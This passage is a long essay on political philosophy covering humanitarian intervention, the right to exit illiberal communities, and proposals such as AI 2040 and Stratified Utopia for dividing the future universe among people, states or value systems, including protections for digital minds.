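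2. Foreigners know too little about a community's history and loyalties to judge how well its government suits it.
3. They must therefore presume some "fit" between the government and the people, unless it is obvious that there is none.
4. Where there is a fit, citizens will probably resist an invasion, and the invader wrongs them by making them fight.
5. So foreigners may not invade a country merely because its government is a tyranny.

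On this view, a government can be illegitimate at home, where its subjects have a right to rebel, but foreigners must still treat it as legitimate. Walzer argues that the subjects are also free not to rebel. They may think a revolt is too dangerous, or still be loyal to their leaders, and an invader takes that decision away from them.

Walzer allowed three exceptions. Foreigners may help a distinct people break away from a state if that people is already fighting for independence on a large scale. If one foreign power has joined a civil war, another may step in to restore the balance. And outsiders may use force against acts that "shock the moral conscience of mankind", by which he meant mainly massacre and enslavement. In 1980 he added the expulsion of very large numbers of people, and said the refugees from East Pakistan could have justified India's invasion just as well as the killings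 did. Victims of such acts don't have to show they can fight for themselves.

### The critics and his reply

Gerald Doppelt, Richard Wasserstrom, David Luban and Charles Beitz objected that Walzer had protected states at the expense of people. Doppelt complained that he placed "the rights of de facto states above those of individuals". Wasserstrom asked how an attack aimed narrowly at a government could take away rights that the government had already taken. All four argued that a state's rights matter only because they protect the people who live in it. In their view, a tyranny violates the rights that its independence is supposed to protect, so it has no moral claim to be left alone. The remaining question for them is whether force would do more good than harm.

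Luban (1980), in *Just War and Human Rights*, made the most precise proposal. He argued that a war is just if it defends basic rights to security and subsistence and does not violate rights more severely than peace would. Because he distinguished the nation from the government ruling it, he allowed outsiders to overthrow a tyrant but not to annex the country. His principle could even justify an invasion to get food if another country's embargo had caused a collapse that threatened people's lives.

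Walzer replied with the case of Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the dictator Anastasio Somoza in September 1978 and overthrew him the following summer. In between, they had to win over other groups with commitments about the government they would set up. Luban thought foreigners should have rescued the rebels in 1978. Walzer answered that a rescue would have cut this bargaining short and let the rescuers and their favourite faction choose the new government. He had a point, but many Nicaraguans died in the second campaign, and the bargain did not last long. Two moderates resigned from the ruling junta within a year of the victory.

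Doppelt also doubted that a civil war counts as self-determination if the side with more weapons wins. Walzer answered that soldiers come from families and villages, and won't fight for long for a regime that has no support there. This seems too optimistic when a government can pay its soldiers with oil money or call in a foreign army.

In another of Walzer's examples, a harsh religious dictatorship with deep local roots rules Algeria, and Sweden has a chemical that would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats with no sense of loss. Walzer is certain that the Swedes should not put it in the water, because the Algerians' religion and politics are valuable to them. Many readers will agree, but the example is weak evidence against invasion, because the chemical directly alters people's minds and an army that removes a dictator does not.

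Luban argues in *The Romance of the Nation State* that the picture of a nation united in its state is a myth that hides class conflict and repression. McMahan's *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination* (1996) develops a similar doubt into an argument about rights. A person's right to run her own life mainly covers choices about herself and does not extend to seriously harming others, and a community's right should have the same limit. When one part of the population abuses another, this is not a single self harming itself. The two groups therefore share no right that a rescuer would violate, at least once the abuse is serious enough.

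McMahan thinks Walzer's rule looks plausible mostly because it is about war. An invasion to stop moderate oppression would usually do more harm than good, and that is reason enough not to invade. If he is right, the case for restraint is much weaker when outsiders have a less harmful way to act. Walzer did not rule out diplomatic and economic pressure, though he found it hard to say where acceptable pressure ends.

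### How well must a state treat its people?

If a state's standing depends on how it treats people, someone has to set the minimum. The American political philosopher John Rawls set it fairly low in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He did not want liberal countries to demand that everyone become liberal. A "decent" people may have an official religion and no competitive elections, but it must avoid aggression, consult the groups that make up its society, and respect a short list of human rights, including rights to life, personal property and freedom from slavery. Other peoples must then treat it as an equal. An "outlaw state" violates these rights or wages war for its own advantage, and others need not tolerate it. In *Walzer and Rawls on Just Wars and Humanitarian Interventions*, Martin finds Walzer's and Rawls's theories similar enough to form something like a unified view, because both justify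 war by appeal to human rights.

In a footnote, Rawls imagined a developed society like the Aztecs', which threatens nobody abroad but keeps its lower class as slaves and sacrifices some of them. He would first make clear to its rulers that they cannot take part in trade and other cooperation while this goes on. If the offences were egregious and sanctions failed, he thought intervention would be acceptable.

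In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), Allen Buchanan argued that recognising a government gives it powers, including a claim against interference and a say in making international law. Those who recognise a persistent abuser therefore help it to commit injustice. He concluded that a new state should be recognised only if it protects basic human rights at home, respects them abroad, and did not come into existence by unjustly destroying a legitimate state. States can withhold recognition without killing anyone, so they can do it even when war would be disastrous.

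Clear criteria for recognising new states were of limited use when Yugoslavia broke up, because the European governments applying them had other priorities. In December 1991 they promised to recognise states that met conditions on democracy and minority rights. The following month their legal commission advised that Macedonia met the conditions but that Croatia's protection for minorities fell short. The governments recognised Croatia within days and kept Macedonia waiting because Greece objected to its name.

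Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman took the argument from rights furthest. In *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009), they call a state legitimate if it adequately protects its own people's human rights and respects those of everyone else. A legitimate state has a right to govern itself, even if outsiders could govern it better. An illegitimate state has no such right, and outsiders may use force against it if the likely harm is proportionate to the abuses they can expect to prevent. They do not think intervention requires a catastrophe. If commandos could free a hundred political prisoners from a dictatorship without killing anyone, they would have no objection in principle. Walzer would object, because he considers political imprisonment ordinary oppression, which he thinks does not justify foreign intervention.

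### Who judges, and who may act?

Somebody has to apply all these theories. Three scholars of empire argue that powerful states will do it, and that weak peoples have good reason to fear the result.

Antony Anghie, a legal historian, argues in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) that European lawyers developed the doctrine of sovereignty partly to explain why non-Europeans lacked it. He begins with Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian who granted that the native peoples of the Americas owned their land but said they must let Spaniards travel, trade and preach there. If they resisted, he said, Spain had a just cause for war, so a standard presented as equal for both sides gave the stronger side a reason to conquer.

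The Ugandan scholar Mahmood Mamdani sees the same pattern in the Responsibility to Protect. He argues that it divides humanity into citizens, who have political rights, and wards, whom others merely keep alive. Mohammed Ayoob, a political scientist born in India, fears a return of the old standard of civilisation. He points out that new states are trying to do in decades what took European rulers centuries of violence. He accepts some humanitarian interventions, but wants them decided by a larger and more representative body than the Security Council, without vetoes.

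Mill's defence of the annexation of Oude supports their suspicion. So does the way Leopold won the Congo, by promising to end the slave trade there. But his victims needed outsiders to enforce the conditions on his rule, so the Congo is also evidence against leaving rulers alone. The objection is also about the people judging a ruler, whose accusations may be true even if they are hypocrites.

A ruler who has lost the right to be left alone has no ground for complaint if somebody stops him, but it doesn't follow that any particular outsider may do so. A court can find that a father has no right to keep his child without allowing an armed neighbour to take her. Before acting, an outsider must also be able to justify the risks to people who have lost no rights, such as the victims, conscripts and civilians in nearby countries. He should have some reason to think that the victims want his help.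 His record and motives also matter, because he will have power over the victims afterwards.

In 1979 the United Nations had to judge both Pol Pot's rule in Cambodia and Vietnam's invasion to end it. West Germany's delegate was probably right that condemning Pol Pot did not commit him to approving the invasion. But the General Assembly could have left Cambodia's seat empty, acting on that condemnation without approving the invasion.

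Walzer's later essay *The politics of rescue* suggests that neighbours are probably best placed to intervene, because they understand something of the local culture. But they can also be dangerous rescuers, because they may want revenge for past conflicts or hope to dominate the region.

### A regime that enslaves a tenth of its people

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, the government keeps one million as slaves. The regime is stable and threatens nobody abroad, and the slaves have not revolted. An invasion would probably succeed but would kill about 200,000 people, many of them slaves.

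| View | Has the ruler lost the right to be left alone? | May outsiders invade? |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | No, if revolt is the test | No |
| Walzer | Yes, because enslavement is an exception | If success is likely and third parties face no terrible risk |
| Luban | Yes, because slavery violates basic rights | If war would violate rights less severely than slavery does |
| Rawls | Yes, because this is an outlaw state | If sanctions have failed |
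| Buchanan | Yes, and the state does not deserve recognition | A separate question, which depends on institutions and costs |
| Altman and Wellman | Yes, because the state is illegitimate | If the harm is proportionate |
| Anti-imperial critics | Possibly | Not on the judgement of powerful states alone |

Mill's rule works badly for minorities. He asked whether the people willing to fight were numerous enough to win, and a tenth of the population could be as brave as anyone and still lose to the other nine-tenths. Mill saw this problem in another setting in 1862. When English writers said that the southern American states had a right to secede, he asked, "Have the slaves been consulted?" About four million people had no say, so he refused to treat the slaveholders' decision as the will of the population. The same objection undermines any claim that a slave state governs itself.

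Most of the others agree that this ruler has lost his right, so their answers depend on the 200,000 deaths. None of them has a formula for comparing a death with a life in slavery. The American Civil War had a similar ratio, killing roughly 700,000 people and ending the enslavement of nearly four million. Few people now wish that slavery had continued. The regime's stability also counts in favour of rescue, because if nobody intervenes, the slaves' children and grandchildren will probably be slaves too. But slaves who would die in the invasion have not agreed to the risk, and nobody can safely ask them.

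The theories disagree when the abuse is milder and outsiders could end it with little loss of life. Suppose that the government only bars the same million people from voting and owning land, and that outsiders could remove it without killing anyone. Altman and Wellman would probably allow the intervention. Walzer would forbid it unless the million were effectively enslaved, as he thought one might argue about Black South Africans under apartheid. Rawls's answer would depend on whether the government still consulted them and protected the rights on his list. Such bloodless rescues have been rare on Earth, so this disagreement has had little practical importance.

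The anti-imperial critics can point to a real case that resembles the imaginary one. Walzer wrote in 1980 that, as far as he knew, enslavement had never been even the pretext for a military intervention, but he had overlooked Ethiopia. Ethiopia joined the League of Nations in 1923 after promising to suppress slavery, and campaigners estimated in the early 1930s that it still had about two million slaves. In 1935 Italy told the League that slavery was one reason Ethiopia was unfit to be a member. Italy then invaded, proclaimed the slaves free, used poison gas and annexed the country.

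A rule like Luban's, which allows rescue but bans annexation, would have prohibited what Italy did. It would not have stopped Mussolini, but neither did the League's rule against aggression. The danger is that a more permissive rule would have given other governments one more excuse not to oppose him.

### Victims who belong to no political community

In a footnote to his reply, Walzer says that slaves take no part in any social or political process of self-determination. If so, his main reason for restraint does not apply to them. The masters may have a community with its own history and may fight to defend it, but McMahan's argument implies that their right to govern themselves does not include a right to own other people.

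Mill's reason for restraint holds only as a warning about what happens after a rescue. People can be free from their masters before they have proved they can run a parliament. But they may not stay free if the rescuers leave and the masters keep their land and weapons. Black citizens in the American South lost the vote in much this way after federal troops withdrew.

The argument from ignorance is also weaker, because a foreigner doesn't need to understand a country's traditions to recognise a slave market. Walzer thinks we can always assume that the victims of murder, slavery and mass expulsion condemn what is happening to them. That assumption is safe for people captured or bred for labour, but it would fail for digital minds designed to enjoy serving their maker. They would have no history apart from him and no wish to revolt, so outsiders could learn nothing about how he treated them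 from Mill's test or the presumption of fit. Walzer's objection to the Swedish chemical seems to count against such a maker, because he would have done to his subjects from the beginning what the Swedes must not do to Algerians. It also counts against a rescuer who rewrote those minds to want freedom.

Whoever the victims are, war does harm and the rescuer may be self-interested. Another of Walzer's reasons for keeping the world divided also still applies, which is that if a single authority enforced rights everywhere and became brutal, nobody would have anywhere to flee. But separate states offer refuge only to people who can get out. Slaves usually can't, which is a problem for philosophers such as Robert Nozick and Chandran Kukathas, who would tolerate very illiberal communities as long as their members are free to leave.

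## Is a right to leave enough protection?

Nozick, an American philosopher, made his case with a thought experiment in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In it, you can create any world you like and fill it with people, but each of them can leave at once for a world of their own design. You cannot keep slaves, because they would imagine the same world without you and go there. A world lasts only if nobody in it can think of a better one whose other members would also want to stay.

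Nozick thought the closest real equivalent was a large number of separate communities, each as strict as its founders wished, with people free to move between them. He saw that a community might keep its members ignorant of the others, and said children would somehow have to learn what else existed. He also believed that a free system would let an adult sell himself into slavery and so permanently give up the right to leave.

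In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Kukathas compared a liberal society to a sea full of islands. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that each island is an association that makes its own rules, and people who won't follow them leave or are excluded. The society is liberal because people can found islands and move between them, even if life on an island is not free at all.

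Kukathas forbids slavery and physical coercion but asks little else of a group. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) discusses his example of Fatima, a village wife and mother who has never wanted another life. Kukathas considers her free because nobody would stop her from leaving, even if she does not know that she could. He admits that his theory would permit female genital mutilation and leave children "at the mercy of their groups", but he accepts this because he does not want a state to decide what is right for people with different moral standards.

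The American blogger Scott Alexander gave a central authority more to do in his essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a new chain of islands, and like-minded people settle them under any rules they choose. A united government, UniGov, prevents wars and gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket out. Every child must take a UniGov class about the other communities and how to reach them. The capital admits anyone, so everyone who leaves has somewhere to go.

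Two of Alexander's rules conflict. Each community may decide how much outside information to let in, but none may refuse the class that presents an unbiased view of the world, so UniGov has to decide what counts as unbiased. UniGov also burns any city that obstructs an exit, a poorly targeted penalty because it would presumably hurt the people who had not yet managed to leave.

### Exit as pressure on rulers

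In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave it (exit) or stay and complain (voice). A ruler who needs taxpayers and workers has a reason to listen if they might go elsewhere. But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, and he concluded that the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries.

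East Germany experienced both effects. About 2.7 million people left for the West between 1949 and August 1961, out of a population of roughly 18 million. In June 1953 the Soviet leadership, alarmed by the losses, told the East German government to stop forcing farmers into collectives. Defenders of exit hope for this kind of discipline, but it didn't last. The government resumed collectivisation, and departures rose again. In 1961 the government built the Berlin Wall, where at least 140 people died over the next 28 years.

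Once the East German government controlled who left, it could use that power to get rid of critics. It released more than 30,000 political prisoners to West Germany for payment. In 1976 it stripped the dissident singer Wolf Biermann of his citizenship while he was on tour there.

In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans escaped that way. Crowds in Leipzig and other cities soon demanded reform, and many of the protesters insisted that they were staying. Hirschman had thought of exit and voice mainly as alternatives, but in a 1993 article on the end of East Germany he argued that they had strengthened each other. The departures showed everyone else how weak the government was. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, which they had not done in 1953, and that probably mattered at least as much.

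Eritrea shows that a government can lose a large part of its population without reforming. Citizens need an exit visa to leave, and the government seldom gives one to people of national service age. National service can last for decades, and a UN inquiry concluded in 2016 that it amounted to enslavement. The UN estimated that about 5,000 people were escaping each month in the mid-2010s. The same ruler has held power since 1993. Many of his opponents now live abroad, where his government expects them to pay it 2 percent of their income.

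North Korea treats leaving without permission as a crime, and China sends back many of the North Koreans it catches, who then face prison and torture. The number reaching South Korea fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 63 in 2021, after North Korea sealed its border during the pandemic, and has recovered only to about 200 a year. South Korea regards North Koreans as its own citizens, as West Germany regarded East Germans, so almost all of their difficulty is in getting out and crossing China.

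### Somewhere to go

Jews in Nazi Germany had the opposite problem, which was finding a country that would admit them. Until 1941 the regime wanted them to leave, although it took most of their property first. In July 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss the refugees, and almost all declined to take many more. Australia's delegate said his country had no racial problem and did not want to import one. The United States admitted at most about 27,000 immigrants a year from Germany and Austria, and by mid-1939 about 300,000 people were on the waiting list.

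In May 1939 the liner *St. Louis* reached Havana with 937 passengers, nearly all Jewish refugees. Cuba let 28 land. The United States and Canada would not take the rest, so the ship returned to Europe, where 254 of them later died in the Holocaust. More than half of Germany's Jews had left by the time the war began, but many had only reached countries that Germany later occupied.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* notes that leaving one state means entering another, which must be willing to admit you. The philosophers' islands avoid this difficulty only if some of them are obliged to take strangers, but Kukathas's islands may exclude anyone they like.

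### People who cannot use the right

Hardly anyone thinks that a right to emigrate makes every other right against a government unnecessary, because emigrating is too great a burden. In *Rights of Exit*, the Canadian legal philosopher Leslie Green (1998) asks whether leaving a church or an ethnic group is so much less risky that members need no other rights against it. For many people it plainly isn't. Green cites two Hutterites, members of a Christian sect that holds its property in common, who sued for a share of the assets after their colony expelled them. Canada's Supreme Court ruled against them in 1970. Whoever holds a share of the future might be both the group and the state, in which case the point about emigration would apply almost directly.

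Susan Moller Okin, a political theorist, argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and are taught by their families from childhood that a woman's place is at home. A woman brought up like this may find leaving almost unthinkable, and the men around her know it, so she can't use the threat of leaving to get better treatment. Okin therefore wanted women to have more say inside their groups as well as a better chance of getting out.

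The British philosopher Brian Barry asked which losses a group may fairly impose on people who leave. In *Culture and Equality* (2001) he accepted that a former Catholic loses the sacraments, and that old friends may stop inviting her to dinner. But he thought the state should prevent or make up for other losses, such as that of a man whose business is ruined by a boycott his former church organised. Barry's distinction allows a group to be close-knit without letting it keep members through fear of losing their livelihoods.

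People who leave a group may still struggle afterwards. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath, 2010) describes the "lost boys" of a polygamous Mormon sect in the United States. Some left by choice, and the sect's leader sent others away because polygamy required fewer young men than young women. Many ended up unemployed or using drugs, and their example may have discouraged other boys from leaving. Ben-Porath recommends that governments interfere less with such groups and do more to help adults who leave find work and a place in society. This would help people in the lost boys' position, but not those who never learn that the help exists.

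### Wisconsin v. Yoder

The law has to deal with children before they are old enough to leave. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers, members of strict Protestant communities, took their children out at 14 or 15, after the eighth grade, and were each fined five dollars. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the parents.

The Amish accepted elementary schooling because they wanted their children to be able to read the Bible, farm and deal with outsiders, according to the extracts in the University of South Carolina's *Wisconsin v Yoder*. They objected to high school because it would take teenagers away from the community, physically and emotionally, during their formative years. Chief Justice Warren Burger found no evidence that leaving school early had endangered the children's health, safety or welfare, according to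 a summary on the legal education site Oyez Oyez Oh Yay.

Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He thought the case was about the children's future, and that a child kept out of high school might be "forever barred from entry into the new and amazing world of diversity". He agreed with the majority about Frieda Yoder because she, alone among the three children, had testified to her own views. Justice Potter Stewart answered, according to *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)* (Morgan, 1986), that nothing suggested the children's beliefs differed from their parents'. Justice Byron White, who also sided with the parents, pointed out that many Amish children leave when they grow up and have to make their way in the world like everyone else.

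White's observation is awkward for the judgment he joined. Missing a year or two of school may do little harm to someone who stays on the farm but a lot to someone who leaves, so the court's decision made leaving harder. Douglas's remedy also has a weakness, because asking a 15-year-old what she wants protects her only if she knows enough about the alternatives to want one of them.

The Amish give their young people a kind of trial exit, called *rumspringa*. *Consenting Adults* (Mazie, 2005) describes how, from the age of 16, they are free of the church's rules for a year or more and can try cars, alcohol and rock music. They then decide whether to be baptised. Anyone who leaves before baptism can usually keep in touch with family, but the church shuns those who leave afterwards. Most young Amish choose to join. That could mean they like the life, or that a year or so of parties and an eighth-grade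 education taught them too little about any other.

### Kukathas's reply

Kukathas answers that every choice means giving something up. If your employer raises your wages, you give up more by resigning, but she has not made you less free. He also thinks that respecting people's consciences includes respecting those who reject freedom of conscience, so a state that makes such people educate their children for independence is imposing its own values on them. And he fears the power a state would need in order to intervene. Green had warned that a society which ignored minorities within groups would be a "mosaic of tyrannies", but Kukathas thinks many small tyrannies are less dangerous than a single large one.

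The comparison with wages fails when a group has made all of a member's alternatives worse. Baccarini and Perhat imagine Meliha, who hates her closed community but has learned none of the skills she would need to live decently outside it. Her community has offered her nothing extra to stay.

Kukathas has a better case about the abuse of power. For much of the twentieth century, Australian officials took Aboriginal children from their families and said it was for their own good. In 2008, Texas authorities removed 439 children and young women from a ranch belonging to the lost boys' sect, against the wishes of some of the women, and the courts soon ordered most of the children returned. But Kukathas's right to leave also requires an outsider strong enough to open the gates if a group locks them, and that outsider could abuse its strength whether or not it also ran schools.

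The philosopher Michael Otsuka would allow illiberal communities if they educated children well enough to choose among societies and to leave without hardship. Baccarini and Perhat doubt that this would last, because a community's leaders would have strong reason to resist education that might lead members to leave or change the community.

### Beings who might never want to leave

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist William Galston held that for a right of exit to be meaningful, a person must know about alternatives, be able to assess them, be free of brainwashing, and be fit to take part in another way of life. The refugees of the 1930s also needed money and a country that would take them, and East Germans needed somebody to open the border. The table combines these needs and applies them to digital minds living on a share whose holder created them.

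| An exit right requires | A failure on Earth | What a creator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Information, and the ability to weigh it | North Korea punishes people for watching foreign broadcasts | Control everything its subjects perceive, and erase their memories of any visitor |
| Means | Nazi Germany took emigrants' property | Own the only hardware they can run on |
| A destination | Cuba, the United States and Canada turned away the *St. Louis* | Create so many minds that no outsider could afford to house them |
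| An enforcer | US officials returned escaped slaves from free states after 1850 | Hide minds from inspectors, or switch them off before anyone could ask |

Outsiders might be able to deal with some of this. They could set aside energy and computers for anyone who leaves, as Alexander's capital sets aside room, and the holder might have to accept automated enforcement of exit as a condition of getting the share. But a digital mind might leave by being copied, which could leave the original behind. Unless the holder also had to delete or release every other copy, a thousand identical minds might remain after one escaped.

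The pressure Hirschman described would also be much weaker. East Germany's rulers worried about emigration because they were losing doctors and engineers who took decades to replace. A ruler who could make new subjects in seconds would lose very little when some left.

A harder problem is that a right to leave helps only those who want to leave. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) revisits Nozick's framework for a world with advanced AI and warns that states could manufacture members whose values remove any desire to go. These members would pass Kukathas's test more easily than Fatima does, because nobody would be holding them and they would tell any visitor that they were content.

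Baccarini and Perhat give a reason not to accept that answer. They describe Meghan, a judge who convicts someone in good faith after an intelligence agency has kept the relevant evidence from her. She follows her own judgement, but the verdict expresses the agency's will. Showing her the evidence and asking her to decide again would remedy this. A similar remedy might work for a copy of a human mind whose memories the holder had edited, if somebody had kept the original memories. It would not work for a being whose creator chose its preferences from the start, because it has no earlier self to restore.

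A creator with full control over a mind could remove the traits that lead people to leave. Parents also shape their children, and nobody concludes that a contented Amish farmer is a slave, but parents have less control. They can't choose a child's temperament, and children meet other people and often don't turn out as planned. States have had less control too. About 2.7 million people left one that had controlled their schools and newspapers for years.

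We don't rely on a right to leave to protect small children. We forbid adults to beat or starve them, whether or not the children complain, and somebody outside the family checks. Beings designed to be content would need the same kind of protection, and perhaps limits on what a creator may make. Those limits would be hard to write, because anyone drafting a ban on minds that cannot want to leave would have to decide how much contentment a creator may build in, and few people would want to require that every new mind be capable of misery.

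## Who proposes dividing the future, and on what terms?

The terms on which people receive their shares would have to include limits on what a holder may create. No government has proposed such terms. The existing proposals come from a handful of researchers and bloggers, mostly writing since 2025, who disagree most about who should hold a share and what law would still apply inside it.

### What division is meant to achieve

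Forethought's division of the galaxies between utilitarians and everyone else works because the majority would place little value on anything beyond the Milky Way. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay about a similar bargain, gives a numerical example. One group values all the resources near Earth at 100 points and all the distant ones at 1, and another group does the reverse. If they split both kinds equally, each group gets 50.5 points. If each group takes all of the kind it prefers, it gets 100 points without having to change the other group's values.

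Division can also leave people with less to fight over. In this example, a group with 100 points could gain only one more by conquering the other, and it might lose everything. Agreeing on a division early could help too. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the space supplement to AI 2040 warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will compete for position as superintelligence approaches instead of cooperating to make it safe.

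Division can also limit the damage from moral error. If everyone follows one wrong plan, the mistake spreads everywhere, whereas a minority with its own share can at least act on a better view and trade with others. Forethought suggests that people who care about digital minds could pay indifferent owners to treat those minds well, much as Britain paid Spain and Portugal to restrict the slave trade. However, an owner who knew this might threaten cruelty to get paid.

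Division works less well if both groups simply want as many galaxies as possible. An equal split then gives each group half of what it wants, and trading galaxies cannot improve on that. Forethought thinks such wants may become more common as people get richer, because they remain once ordinary wants are satisfied. They need not be noble, since someone might want to collect galaxies for their own sake or fill them with shrines to himself.

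Goldstein and Salib (2026) answer in *Liberalism Forever* that even these groups can gain from trade. If one specialised in propulsion and the other in turning matter into computers, together they would reach and use more of the universe than either could alone. That is probably right, but each group would still want the other's half.

The example also assumes that neither group minds what the other does with its share. A reader of *Stratified Utopia* objected that some people's ideal worlds horrify others. One person sees wild nature as a pit of suffering, and another thinks life managed by AI would be torture. The author replied that few people hold views that clash over the same resources, but admitted having no good answer for cases where they do.

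This is a bigger problem than the reply suggests. Many people oppose slavery, and most of them oppose it wherever it happens. They would not get 99 percent of what they want if the slaveholders moved to another galaxy. The Missouri Compromise satisfied only those who could tolerate slavery on the other side of the line. A division most people could accept would therefore need at least a few rules that apply inside every share.

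### People, states and value systems

The proposals imagine three kinds of holder.

| Holder | Who would control the share | What could go wrong for its inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The owner, or whoever buys it | One person's whims become their law |
| A state | Whoever controls the government | A dictatorship may never end |
| A value system, such as a religion or utilitarianism | Whoever, or whatever AI, interprets it | Nobody inside may be able to challenge the interpretation |

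The categories can overlap. A dictatorship could seize its citizens' shares, and people who share a faith could pool theirs. A value system cannot run anything by itself, so a share given to one really goes to a person, organisation or machine that claims to know what the values require.

### The AI 2040 epilogue

The AI Futures Project calls AI 2040 the least bad plan it knows of. The plan discusses dividing space only in an epilogue and a supplement. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team worried a discussion of how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

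In the scenario, superintelligent AI advises human governments on how to settle the stars. People receive claims to space resources and may sell them. One reader estimates that each person's claim would average about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. *Contra AI 2040* reports that one plan in the epilogue sets aside 10 percent of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement considers making people wait before they sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. According to Forethought, the supplement also suggests putting an enforcer on every colonising probe to protect property rights.

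The scenario bans slavery and torture in every share. It leaves the exact boundaries of the ban to superintelligent AI, partly because nobody has worked out which experiences count as bad for the being that has them. One reader asked why AI that could answer that question would not also solve the rest of moral philosophy before anyone divided the future. One author replied that it probably could, and that people should mostly leave these questions to it. He said the team had wanted to sketch in concrete detail what a solution might look like, so the terms are closer to an illustration than to a draft treaty.

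The right to sell has drawn the most criticism. By a rough estimate, the reachable universe holds as much ordinary matter as 20 billion Milky Ways, or about two for each of ten billion people. If buyers offered everything people now own, about $500 trillion, for all of these, the price would be around $25,000 a galaxy, and a billionaire could buy 40,000.

*Contra AI 2040* compares the scheme to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The essay argues that in space the losers would lose years of life, because an owner with a thousand times the energy could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. It also predicts that people would take reckless risks to get rich before the division. It proposes either banning sales or handing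 out most of the resources later.

The Russian comparison probably overstates how desperate people would be to sell. Russians sold their vouchers during an economic collapse, while AI 2040 has governments paying each person a dividend worth $1.6 million a year by 2035. People that rich could afford to wait for a good price, but they might still sell cheaply because a galaxy they will never visit means little to them.

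Another reader doubted that most people would sell, expecting some to keep their claims so that newly created beings could worship them, and others because they wanted a harem in space. If so, the people most determined to keep their shares would include some of those least fit to rule anyone. Selling is also risky, because a kind owner could sell to a cruel one. Any promise about how inhabitants live would therefore have to bind every later buyer as well as the first holder.

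### Fanatics with galaxies

The same reader objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. The reader thought that bans on slavery and torture would not be nearly enough, and that even without atrocities such people would waste most of the good their shares could produce.

A defender of the scenario answered that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose ideas control the future, with no guarantee that the winner would be any better. He argued that people once fought constantly over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other arrangements they have tried. He also suggested that the rules might include a right to leave, and doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same beliefs for more than a couple of thousand years.

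The German settlement of 1648 partly supports him, though it also protected minorities inside each prince's territory. His prediction about dogma is more doubtful. Another participant pointed out that a believer could tell an AI to keep him faithful. Others might do the same to prove their devotion, and the practice could spread through a whole community without anyone planning it. The result would be lock-in, an arrangement so stable that later generations cannot change it. The defender thought this would affect only a small part of the universe. He suggested a general rule against permanent commitments by people who do not understand what they are giving up, but admitted that a ban on brainwashing would be harder to define than a ban on slavery.

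### A bargain between governments

In August 2026 a writer on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, raised a different fear about plans like AI 2040. The United States and China might develop advanced AI together and agree that each could do as it liked with a share of the universe, perhaps proportional to its population. A dictator could then hold power over as many as 10^52 future people. The writer granted that a dictator might not want to make those people miserable, but found it frightening that an enforceable deal would guarantee him the power to do so.

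AI 2040's epilogue does not propose this bargain, because it gives claims to people rather than governments. But the rest of the plan leaves existing rulers in place. Alexander explains that once researchers have made AI trustworthy, it takes over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons. The American president and China's paramount leader keep making day-to-day policy. If somebody attempts a coup and tries to launch the missiles, the AI refuses.

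AI that blocks coups could also protect a dictator from being overthrown, as Britain protected the Indian princes Mill complained about. Alexander also expects people will probably have conquered ageing by 2100. Dictatorships on Earth have usually ended when the ruler died or lost power, and under this arrangement the ruler might do neither. Individual claims would give little protection if the government could tax or confiscate them.

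Refusing to bargain with a dictatorship is also dangerous, because it might lead to a race in which one side builds superintelligence carelessly, or to a war to stop one side from building it. The writer who raised the alarm knew of no plan that avoided permanent dictatorship without being much more dangerous in other ways. But a bargain need not promise each side complete freedom within its share. China and the United States could agree not to attack each other's galaxies and also agree on rules that both must follow within their own.

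### Layers of the universe for different values

*Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing the universe between kinds of values, and its author expects most people to hold some of each. The resources near Earth would go to ordinary values, such as raising children or going to parties at weekends, and the distant galaxies would go to more exotic ones, such as creating as much happiness as possible. The essay imagines ten layers, the innermost being the present world without extreme poverty or factory farming. Layers further out contain people with mechanical bodies, then simulated worlds and minds unlike ours. The outermost might contain no people, only matter arranged to satisfy some refined ideal.

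The author gives this future about a 5 percent chance, from four rough guesses:

- a 75 percent chance that resources go to the values that care about them most;
- a 50 percent chance that neither kind of value dominates when the division happens;
- a 45 percent chance that the two kinds still want different things by then;
- a 30 percent chance that the arrangement lasts.

Multiplying them gives just over 5 percent. The numbers are only guesses, but they show that the author is less confident that the division would last than that it would be fair.

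The essay also proposes firewalls to stop information from the outer layers reaching the inner ones, so that ordinary life does not come to seem trivial. This would deprive people of the information they need to exercise a right to leave. The author sees that this is unjust and suggests moving people to an outer layer when they die, if they would approve on reflection. Somebody else would have to decide whether they would approve, because they would have lived their whole lives unaware of the question.

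### Markets and elections

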